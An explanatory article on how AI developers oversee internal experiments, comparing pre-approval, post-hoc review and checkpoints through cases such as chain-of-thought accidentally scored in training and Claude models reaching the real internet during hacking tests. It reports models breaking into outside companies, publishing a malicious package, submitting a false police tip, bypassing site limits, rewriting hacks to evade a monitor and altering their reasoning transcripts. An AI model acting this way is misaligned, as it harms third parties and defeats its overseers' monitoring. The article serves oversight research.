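# How AI developers oversee their own experiments: approval in advance, review afterwards, and checkpoints at set thresholds

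## What internal AI experiments are and three ways to oversee them

An internal AI experiment is a training run, test or trial use of an algorithm or model inside a company, whether or not the company later releases it. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and other developers run them constantly. Most change something small, such as the mix of training data or how a program scores a model's answers. A few involve the most capable models in existence, months before anyone outside the company uses them.

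AI companies largely oversee this work themselves. Their staff decide which experiments need approval in advance, which are reviewed afterwards, and which may run until they reach an agreed limit. Regulators have paid more attention to the release of models. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace this focus to ordinary product law, which assumes that risk comes from outside use and imposes duties when a product enters the market. That assumption fits AI less and less well. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models (the most capable of their time), writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself.

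### From idea to release

A new model begins with a researcher's idea, such as a different way of rewarding good answers, and a trial on a small model. If the trial looks promising, the company trains a large one. The large model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing and code. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and an automatic process adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher score. The company then tests the model's abilities and behaviour. After that, employees and automated systems inside the company start using it for real work, which is called internal deployment, before customers get access.

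Each of these steps can go wrong. A small trial can mislead, because a weak model may never find a loophole that a stronger one finds quickly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on internal deployment from the research organisation Apollo Research, notes that mistakes in designing a training environment can directly reward unwanted behaviour. The model's training score then rises while the model gets worse, so the fault is easy to miss.

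Tests can do damage too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, the company's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. A model can also pass its tests and still fail when staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released for limited internal use. Staff use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

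The period before release can be long. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and Stix and colleagues count more than a year between the completion of the company's Voice Engine and its public release. Development and internal use also overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". It also quotes a similar remark from OpenAI, whose researchers used the coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. So a model may be working on its successor before its own development has ended. If that model has a fault, it can pass the fault on, for instance through training data it writes for the next model.

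### How internal work differs from release

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues prefer to count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model. This broader definition has a practical advantage, because under the narrower one a model stops counting on the day of its release, even if it still writes the company's training code.

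The most obvious difference is in safeguards. A public model refuses harmful requests and has filters and monitoring systems around it. Inside the company, researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. There are good reasons for some of this. Testing the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack would mostly measure the refusal. OpenAI says it reduced safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach so that it could test cyber risks fully.

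In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their comparison of internal and public safeguards speculative because outsiders had so little information, but more is available now. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows at the think tank GovAI, warned reporters that developers often run powerful models with key safeguards off. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Chan as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan added that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model.

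Chan called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not link them to a specific case. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards in the test behind the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during testing. These statements support Chan's warning about testing, but they don't show how much protection applies to everyday staff use.

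Employees also have wider access to models than customers do. Customers use a model through a metered and logged interface. Kwon and Casper describe how an employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to the company's private code or let it start training runs. Some companies also appear to let staff train their own variants of a model, which are then hard to track.

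When a public product misbehaves, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Internal failures don't get this outside attention, so what outsiders learn depends on what the company chooses, or is legally required, to disclose. Stix and colleagues add that a company has less incentive to perfect a system that only its own staff will see. They expect developers to find many faults in internal systems only after something has failed in use.

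### Three models of oversight

If outsiders cannot catch a faulty experiment, someone inside the company has to, and there are three basic ways to arrange this. Pre-approval means an experiment may not start until someone other than the people who designed it has agreed. Post-hoc review means examining an experiment's records during or after the run, without having approved it first. A checkpoint is a set stage, date or measured level at which work must stop for review.

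Engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a version of a model saved during or after training. From here on, "snapshot" means a saved version, and "checkpoint" always means a stop for review. The two often go together, since a reviewer who stops a training run needs a snapshot to test.

| | Pre-approval | Post-hoc review | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Someone other than the authors | The authors start the experiment; a reviewer judges it later | The authors start the experiment; a reviewer decides whether it may continue |
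| When? | Before the start | During the run or after it | At a point fixed in advance |
| On what evidence? | The plan and any smaller trials | Scores, logs and transcripts (the stored records of what a model read, wrote and did) | The records so far, plus tests of the latest snapshot |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The experiment never starts | The experiment carries on and its results stay in use | The experiment runs to the set point and stops |

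The bottom row matters most in practice, because reviewers are busy and sometimes nobody acts. Under pre-approval, a team whose request is neglected will complain until someone reads it. When a post-hoc review is neglected, the experiment continues and the team has no reason to complain, so there is no record of the missing review unless someone keeps a list of reviews due.

Real arrangements combine the models. Stix and colleagues recommend testing a system for dangerous abilities and for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before staff may use it, which is pre-approval if someone independent must accept the results. They also suggest that an oversight board review internal usage daily, which is post-hoc review, and that companies adopt "if-then" policies, in which reaching a set threshold triggers further tests and restrictions. OpenAI has moved towards pre-approval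 for training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe.

### One experiment under each model

To see the differences, suppose a team is training a model to repair software. The existing score counts how many automatic checks the repaired program passes. Colleagues complain that the model abandons jobs halfway, so the team decides to award extra points when the model finishes a job and reports it as complete. But a mistake in the scoring program leaves out the requirement that the job be finished. From the first hour of a four-week training run, the model earns the extra points for reporting a job as complete, even when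 it isn't.

Under pre-approval, the team writes a short proposal and waits a few days for a reviewer. The proposal is sensible, but the scoring program contains an error, so a reviewer who reads only the proposal will approve the faulty run. A reviewer who asks for the scoring program, or for a few transcripts from a small trial, is much more likely to catch the error. If the reviewer catches it, the large model never learns the habit. Meanwhile, several other teams with harmless changes wait in the same queue.

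With post-hoc review, the run starts the same afternoon. The score rises as hoped, so nobody has a reason to look closer. In the third week, a reviewer reads a sample of transcripts and finds that the model has reported repairs it never made. The team can restart from a snapshot taken before the change, but would lose nearly three weeks of computing. During the time to detection, which runs from the start of the lapse until someone responsible notices it, another group has also used a later snapshot to generate training data, and someone now has to trace that data.

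This also assumes that the records are good and that somebody reads them well, and neither is certain. Chan told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face breach were "super, super unreliable", and Manning said those agents had tried to modify their own reasoning transcripts, according to Gioino.

Suppose the team may start at once but must pause the run after seven days until a reviewer has looked at the scores and a sample of transcripts. If the reviewer finds the fault, the company loses a week of training. If the reviewer misses it, the run resumes and is no safer than if someone had carelessly approved it in advance. Harmless runs longer than seven days must also pause, while a three-day experiment finishes without any checkpoint review.

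Approval in advance delays every experiment, including the harmless ones, while review afterwards avoids that delay but lets a faulty experiment run until somebody notices. Checking more often shortens that interval but brings some of the delay back. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the same tension for audits, where frequent ones keep the assurance relevant but create friction for both development and safety teams. A slow approval queue also holds up safety research, which consists largely of internal experiments.

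The harm from discovering a problem late depends on the experiment. The team in the example can repeat its training run, but nobody can undo a break-in at another company. Waiting a few days before running an experiment that might lead to a break-in seems worthwhile.

### Checkpoints by stage, by time and by capability

How well checkpoints work as a compromise depends a good deal on what triggers a stop. A company can tie the stop to a stage of development ("no staff use until the tests are complete"), to elapsed time ("stop after seven days") or to measured capability ("stop if the model passes this test of hacking ability"). Most company safety policies contain something similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, lists timetables for evaluations and conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

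The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models uses a wider range of triggers. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute, development stage, who has access or other criteria. A trigger point alone requires developers to test but not to stop work, so it is closer to a scheduled post-hoc review than to a checkpoint.

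In the invented experiment, the time-based checkpoint halts the run on day seven. A stage-based checkpoint, placed before staff use, halts it after four weeks, when the borrowed snapshot has already been used elsewhere. A capability-based checkpoint might never halt it, because the fault made the model less truthful without making it better at anything dangerous. A test of hacking ability, for example, would show nothing unusual.

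That is no argument against capability checkpoints, which address a different danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets a High threshold, past which the company will not deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Past a second threshold, called Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The weak point of any such threshold is measurement, because a developer that tests rarely or badly may not notice until a model is well past it.

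A checkpoint set by elapsed time, such as seven days, needs no special measurement, and nobody can dispute when it has been reached. But elapsed time doesn't indicate risk, which may differ from one week of a training run to the next.

Stages have a different problem, because internal work does not divide neatly into them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. It assigns containment to the first, alignment tests and close monitoring to the second, and protection against misuse at scale to the third. Kwon and Casper argue that these boundaries blur because companies can keep training, connecting and copying internal systems without the fixed versions that customers demand. They conclude that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk when one system can call on others, change the code those systems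 depend on and launch training runs. A company that relies on stages therefore has to decide what counts as a new one, and the people best placed to say that nothing important has changed in an experiment are usually the people running it.

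## A training error nobody noticed: Anthropic's models scored on their reasoning

Anthropic made a real scoring mistake like the one in the invented software-repair experiment. It meant to keep its models' reasoning out of the score used to train them, but in April 2026 it disclosed that the scoring code had been able to read that reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. (An episode is one attempt at one task during reinforcement learning.) The same error had also affected two earlier models.

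### Why Anthropic wanted the reasoning left unscored

A modern model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to find out what the model is trying to do. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

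A model's written reasoning stays useful only while training doesn't reward the model for making it look better. Suppose a model is filling in an expense report, cannot find a receipt, and writes in its reasoning that it will invent a figure. The scorer would not have spotted the invented figure in the report, but it reads the reasoning and takes off points. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model either to stop inventing figures or to keep inventing them without saying so in its reasoning. The score rises equally in both cases, and a developer who reads the reasoning afterwards will find nothing wrong in either.

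Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report for Mythos Preview, also warns that scoring the chain of thought could distort the results of behavioural tests, even when the training tasks look quite different from the tests. Anthropic relies partly on these tests to judge whether a model is pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and they lose their value if training has taught the model to do well on them in some narrow way.

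Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning gives a complete account of how the model reasons. It makes the weaker claim that a model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a topic that never appears in the text, because long sequences of steps need the text as working space.

The rule was in place well before Mythos Preview. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) amended its system card (a developer's published report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

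### What went wrong, and for how long

Anthropic trains its models in "environments", which combine tasks with code that scores the attempts. In some of these, what Anthropic calls a technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's chain of thought. The affected environments covered office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the scorer included a preference model, a separate AI model that judges how good an answer is. Anthropic has redacted part of its account to protect intellectual property, and the public version includes no explanation of how the error arose.

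Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had reported a smaller error with the same result. It affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training, all of which involved a simulated user asking for long reports on topics related to misuse. An older case, involving Claude Opus 4, appears in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The cause in that case seems to have been confusion inside the company about whether it wanted to avoid scoring the reasoning.

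The larger error also affected a model released after its disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) dates the release of Opus 4.7 to 16 April, nine days after the risk report. According to a reader's comment under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the error had affected 7.8% of that model's episodes. Presumably Anthropic had done most of the training before it found the error. In late May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reported that the company had again accidentally scored the model's reasoning, this time in roughly 0.1% of episodes.

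| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | The smaller error |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic gives no share | The larger error |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | The larger error |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | The larger error |
| Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% | "Technical errors", not described further |

In describing the larger error, Anthropic does not say when it began or when anyone found it. The error must have begun before Anthropic finished training Opus 4.6, so no later than early February 2026, and the company disclosed it on 7 April. The Opus 4.6 system card's discussion of the reasoning text mentions only the smaller error, even in the version revised on 6 March. That suggests nobody had found the larger one by then, though Anthropic may simply not have updated that passage. If the company did find it after 6 March, the error went undetected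 for at least a month, and probably a good deal longer, since Opus 4.6 was trained before its release.

### Redwood Research's criticism and Anthropic's account

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, bases its criticism on the fact that Anthropic repeated the error. It argues that after the first, smaller error, Anthropic should have reworked its development process so that at least this mistake could not happen again.

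Opus 4.6 had already been trained with the larger error when Anthropic reported the smaller one, so the company did not reintroduce a problem it had fixed. But it apparently did not search thoroughly for other errors after finding the first, which is still a failure of process. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so a search at the start of that month might have kept the error out of only part of that model's training, but it could also have kept it out of Opus 4.7's.

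Redwood is mostly worried about later models. Developers plan to rely on safety tests to decide whether they can proceed, and a similar mistake could make those tests unreliable. For example, a team might accidentally train a model on scenarios that resemble its tests for misbehaviour, and so teach the model to recognise when it is being tested. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as AI systems take over more of the development work, because current systems mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check. It writes that errors of this type "could be fatal" in riskier deployments.

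It also praises Anthropic for disclosing the problem, and concedes that protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority because the company's risk report does not rely heavily on it. It does not treat these incidents as representative of how carefully Anthropic does its safety work in general.

Anthropic had already accepted part of Redwood's argument. Its risk report states that the company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not believe these errors pose significant safety risks at this level of capability, but concedes that the same standard of work would not be good enough for stronger models. Redwood roughly agrees on both points and adds that the mistake could have been prevented with little effort. The fall to 0.1% in Opus 4.8 suggests that Anthropic has since fixed most of the problem. The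 risk section of that model's system card gives the figure in a single sentence and does not explain what the company changed or whether the remaining cases came from the old bug or a new one.

### How much damage the error did

Anthropic does not know whether the training error affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason without showing it, or to keep a secret. It thinks some effect is plausible, but its tests of these abilities gave mixed results. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor. When writing long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a similar test that Anthropic keeps private, it did about as well as its predecessor. In a third test, an automated questioner tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and Mythos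 Preview guarded it less well than Opus 4.6 had.

A more striking change came one model earlier, with Opus 4.6. Its system card reports that the model mentioned the secret side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic does not list among the models with the larger error. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons why the models did not reliably mention side tasks: they had learned from reasoning written by earlier models, and they sometimes put reasoning-like text into their answers, which training does score. It did not mention the larger error, so it was trying to explain an odd result without one of the relevant facts. The timing is consistent with the error being a cause, but much else changed between the two models, and the published tests cannot separate the causes.

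A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* points out that the exposure fell from 7.8% in Opus 4.7 to 0.1% in Opus 4.8, with no significant change in SHADE-Arena results or in tests of how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing. If the exposure had done serious damage, one might expect those results to change once most of it was removed. The comparison is rough and only weakly reassuring, though. Claude models learn early in training from the reasoning of their predecessors, so Opus 4.8 may have inherited habits from models that the error affected.

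Other commenters disagree about whether the exposure could have mattered. One argues that only the result counts on an office or computer task, so the scorer would have ignored the reasoning. Another replies that a language model acting as scorer would naturally give a lower score when the reasoning states an intention to cheat. Anthropic's mention of preference models supports this reply for at least some of the episodes. A simple program that only compares a number with the right answer, however, would not use the reasoning even if it had full access to it.

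Redwood guesses in its post that these accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It thinks the Claude models' habit of thinking in the answer itself matters more. It also expects that scoring the reasoning mostly changes whether a model writes down thoughts it could have left out, and does little to improve its ability to do hard thinking silently. If so, Anthropic's weaker claim about long sequences of steps largely holds.

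Large damage therefore looks unlikely. A small effect is much harder to rule out, especially on rare remarks such as admissions of cheating, because the evidence would be remarks the model no longer makes.

### Which checks would have caught it

Approving the plan in advance would not have prevented this error, because any reasonable reviewer would have agreed to a proposal to train on office tasks and leave the reasoning unscored. Checking that a team has carried out its plan is a separate job that requires looking at what the scorer actually receives.

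Anthropic says that before training it checked the environments as well as the plans. One evaluation looked for mismatches between instructions and scores, and for opportunities for "reward hacks", which are ways of earning points without properly doing the task. It found many faults, which staff fixed. The company has not measured how many faults the evaluation misses, and acknowledges that some bad environments got through. A separate evaluation looked for environments that might encourage a model to seek power or resources, and found none of concern. As Anthropic describes them, neither evaluation checked what the scorer could read.

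During training, automatic monitors also searched the episodes for bad behaviour. Anthropic tested a key component on realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alarm. The misses included cases where a model did only the part of a task that would count towards the score. The company then took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less conspicuous. Every hack still raised the alarm after one rewrite, but about 40% no longer did after up to ten rounds, in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning.

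This monitor is fairly strong for its purpose, but it was probably the wrong tool for catching this error. The error was in what the scorer received, so the model might have done nothing unusual in an affected episode, and its transcript could look ordinary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review before wide staff use. That review was probably also the wrong tool, because its aim was to make sure the model would not damage internal systems.

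Code review might have caught the error, depending on where the bug was, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If each faulty environment passed the whole transcript to its scorer, a reviewer who knew the rule could have spotted the mistake in a few lines of code. If the bug was in shared code, someone reviewing a single environment might have seen nothing suspicious. In what it labels speculation, Redwood Research suggests that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them kept the reasoning out of scoring.

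An automatic test looks more promising. Redwood describes one that changes only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and runs the scorer again. If the score changes, the scorer is using the reasoning. Some scorers give slightly different results each time, so the test has to allow for that variation and could miss a very weak influence. But it works even if nobody understands the code. A company could require every environment to pass before training starts, as a form of automated pre-approval, or repeat the test during training and halt the run if an environment fails. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before use would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Once built, it would barely delay harmless experiments.

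Even a manual audit afterwards would probably have caught the larger error. Redwood proposes reading the exact input to the scorer in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that such a sample contains none of them is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The auditor would have to know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault, which Redwood does not take for granted. An audit of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have come too late for that model, but Redwood thinks it would have taken only a few person-hours and might have protected Mythos Preview.

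A sample is much less likely to catch a rare error. At the 0.1% reported for Opus 4.8, a sample of 100 episodes has only about a 10% chance of including a faulty one, and an auditor would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. At 0.01%, the upper limit for the smaller error in Opus 4.6, the auditor would need to read about 30,000. Nobody will read that many by hand for every model, so developers need the automatic test to catch rare errors.

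### The same error at OpenAI

In its April post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later reported the same kind of mistake as Anthropic's. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which assesses OpenAI's account, explains that some of the language models scoring recent OpenAI models had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scorer handled 1.5% of episodes. Even well-informed outsiders evidently could not detect the mistake from the finished models.

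OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects when training scores a model's reasoning, and running it on past training runs. This was a review afterwards, too late for the affected models, but OpenAI can use the same system on later runs. Redwood hopes this will prevent a recurrence.

OpenAI also did more to measure the damage than Anthropic did in its risk report. It compared scorers with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable difference in their scores. A measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same result on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

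Redwood Research mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that serious harm was unlikely. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It still worries that the training suppressed rare statements. For example, a model that mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected episodes, and lost points each time, might learn to stop mentioning it while the general measure stayed flat. Redwood put the chance that the training had done something like this at around 3%.

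That assessment still depends on trusting OpenAI. The company added answers to its post after Redwood asked for missing information, but it keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. That scale determines how much even a weak influence on the score could change a model. Redwood writes that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

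## Searching the records afterwards: Anthropic's transcript reviews

OpenAI found its scoring error by searching the records of past training runs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its own records to find out whether Claude models had reached the real internet during tests of their hacking ability and attacked anyone there. It found four incidents, the oldest of which had gone undetected for about seven months.

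Anthropic oversaw these tests mostly through fairly limited reviews afterwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Its monitoring of internal coding agents was more developed, but evaluations, especially those built by outside suppliers, had received little attention.

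### The first search and the transcripts it missed

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic regularly runs such exercises before a release, without the safeguards against hacking that its public models have. This is safe only if the practice network is sealed off from real networks.

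Some exercises from Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had internet access because of a misconfiguration, although Anthropic had told the model that it had none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed the open connection.

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The same day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July they had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

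The three incidents involved six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

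The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it went undetected for around three months. The search took about a day, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone decided to look. Live monitoring would also have had plenty of time to detect the incidents, because each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity.

The quick search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic explained on 9 September that it had used an "agentic" search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant records, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. They recorded a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic had released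 both the finished Opus 4.6 and its successor before anyone at the company knew about the incident.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models had kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. For the September report, researchers restarted the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about the consequences. It regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Reviewers in a hurry can easily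 take a model's account of its own actions in a transcript at face value.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident, Anthropic started its review again with roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to hacking, records from reinforcement learning, and the logs of helper agents that models start for parts of a task.

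A filter first searched this collection for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then read the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents. According to Anthropic, it found no others of similar or worse severity.

The filter was deliberately crude, since many harmless transcripts contain a web address. It let through 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read. At one minute each, a single reader would need about 77 working years, and a minute is far too short to review a record of 30 hours' work.

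The result is decent evidence that few, if any, further break-ins of this kind are in the records Anthropic searched, though it is weaker than the size of the search suggests. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test of the method. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen (0.5^4). Whoever designed the search also already knew what those four looked like.

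Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the filter did not flag would help little, for the same reason that sampling works badly on rare scoring errors. Even if reviewers read 3,000 and found no incidents, the rest could still include as many as 470,000. The four known incidents came from seven runs. To find incidents this rare, a developer needs a filter that detects the traces they leave.

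This filter looked for traces of the internet, so it could easily miss lapses that left none, such as the scoring error that exposed models' reasoning during training. It might also miss a model that damaged files on an isolated internal machine. The search also had a severity threshold. Anthropic reported finding nothing as bad as the four break-ins, which left open how many milder cases there were.

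### Four kinds of unintended action, and a false police tip

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed some of the milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four categories. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, reached data that a site kept behind a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

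More details of one of them became public because the police spoke about it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about a case listed there. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it.

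It is less certain when Anthropic noticed. In *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, Mitchell (2026), citing TechCrunch, says it was more than two months after the submission, so after 18 September. If that is right, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of finding out, and most of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company knew.

| Lapse | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | When it told those affected |
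|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Reportedly after 18 September | 7 October |

This also means that the search of 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic had finished by 9 September, did not bring the tip to anyone's attention. The transcript may not have been in the collection, or Claude may have read it and ranked it well below a break-in, which would have been reasonable given what the search was meant to find.

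The police complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). In a statement quoted by Fortune, the department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic's judgement of the impact seems right, since no detective appears to have spent time on the tip. But that was because of how the website handled spam, which Anthropic had no part in. If the site had passed the tip on, detectives could have followed it up for two months before anyone at the company could have warned them. The police have a good case that the delay mattered, even though the tip did no damage.

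The model in Philadelphia was on the live web because its task required it. The AI Security Institute also deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, when it tested Mythos 5's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August and no longer leaves access on as standard.

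### How findings became rules

By the end of August, Anthropic had turned what it learned from the break-ins into practices for anyone running hacking tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Most of these practices correspond to something that had gone wrong.

| What Anthropic found afterwards | What testers should now do |
|---|---|
| A misconfiguration had left a supposedly sealed test online | Cut off the internet by default, and verify the set-up before every evaluation |
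| The prompt claimed there was no internet access, and set no limits on where to search | State the permitted targets, actions and networks, and phrase the limits as instructions |
| Models that could not reach the intended target went looking for others | Confirm beforehand that the exercise can be solved |
| No one stepped in during runs that lasted many hours | Run a live monitor that ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model leaves its scope |

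Before the evaluation begins, testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox (the isolated environment where it will run) under close human supervision. Anthropic asked every outside organisation involved to commit to these practices, and says it follows them too.

This is a large step towards control in advance, but most tests still don't need pre-approval. A tester can work through the list, decide that the set-up is sound, and start. The process is stricter for tests that need the internet. Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds, so someone other than the designer has a say before the test begins.

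The August practices covered hacking tests, so they would not have applied to a repeat of the Philadelphia experiment, which involved inventing tasks for random web pages. In October Anthropic went further. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the cut applies to all of them until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Within eleven weeks of its first search, Anthropic had gone from sampling transcripts after a test to ruling out a class of tests in advance.

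Anthropic's training environments had gone through something similar in the spring. The August post attributes the exposed reasoning described in the previous section to several misconfigurations in the shared software behind the environments, where messy code had accumulated. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for roughly a month and rebuilt that software. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Every environment that needed fixing then had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. This requirement is much closer to approval in advance, and it is consistent with the much smaller share of exposed episodes in Opus 4.8.

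### What Anthropic gained by looking afterwards

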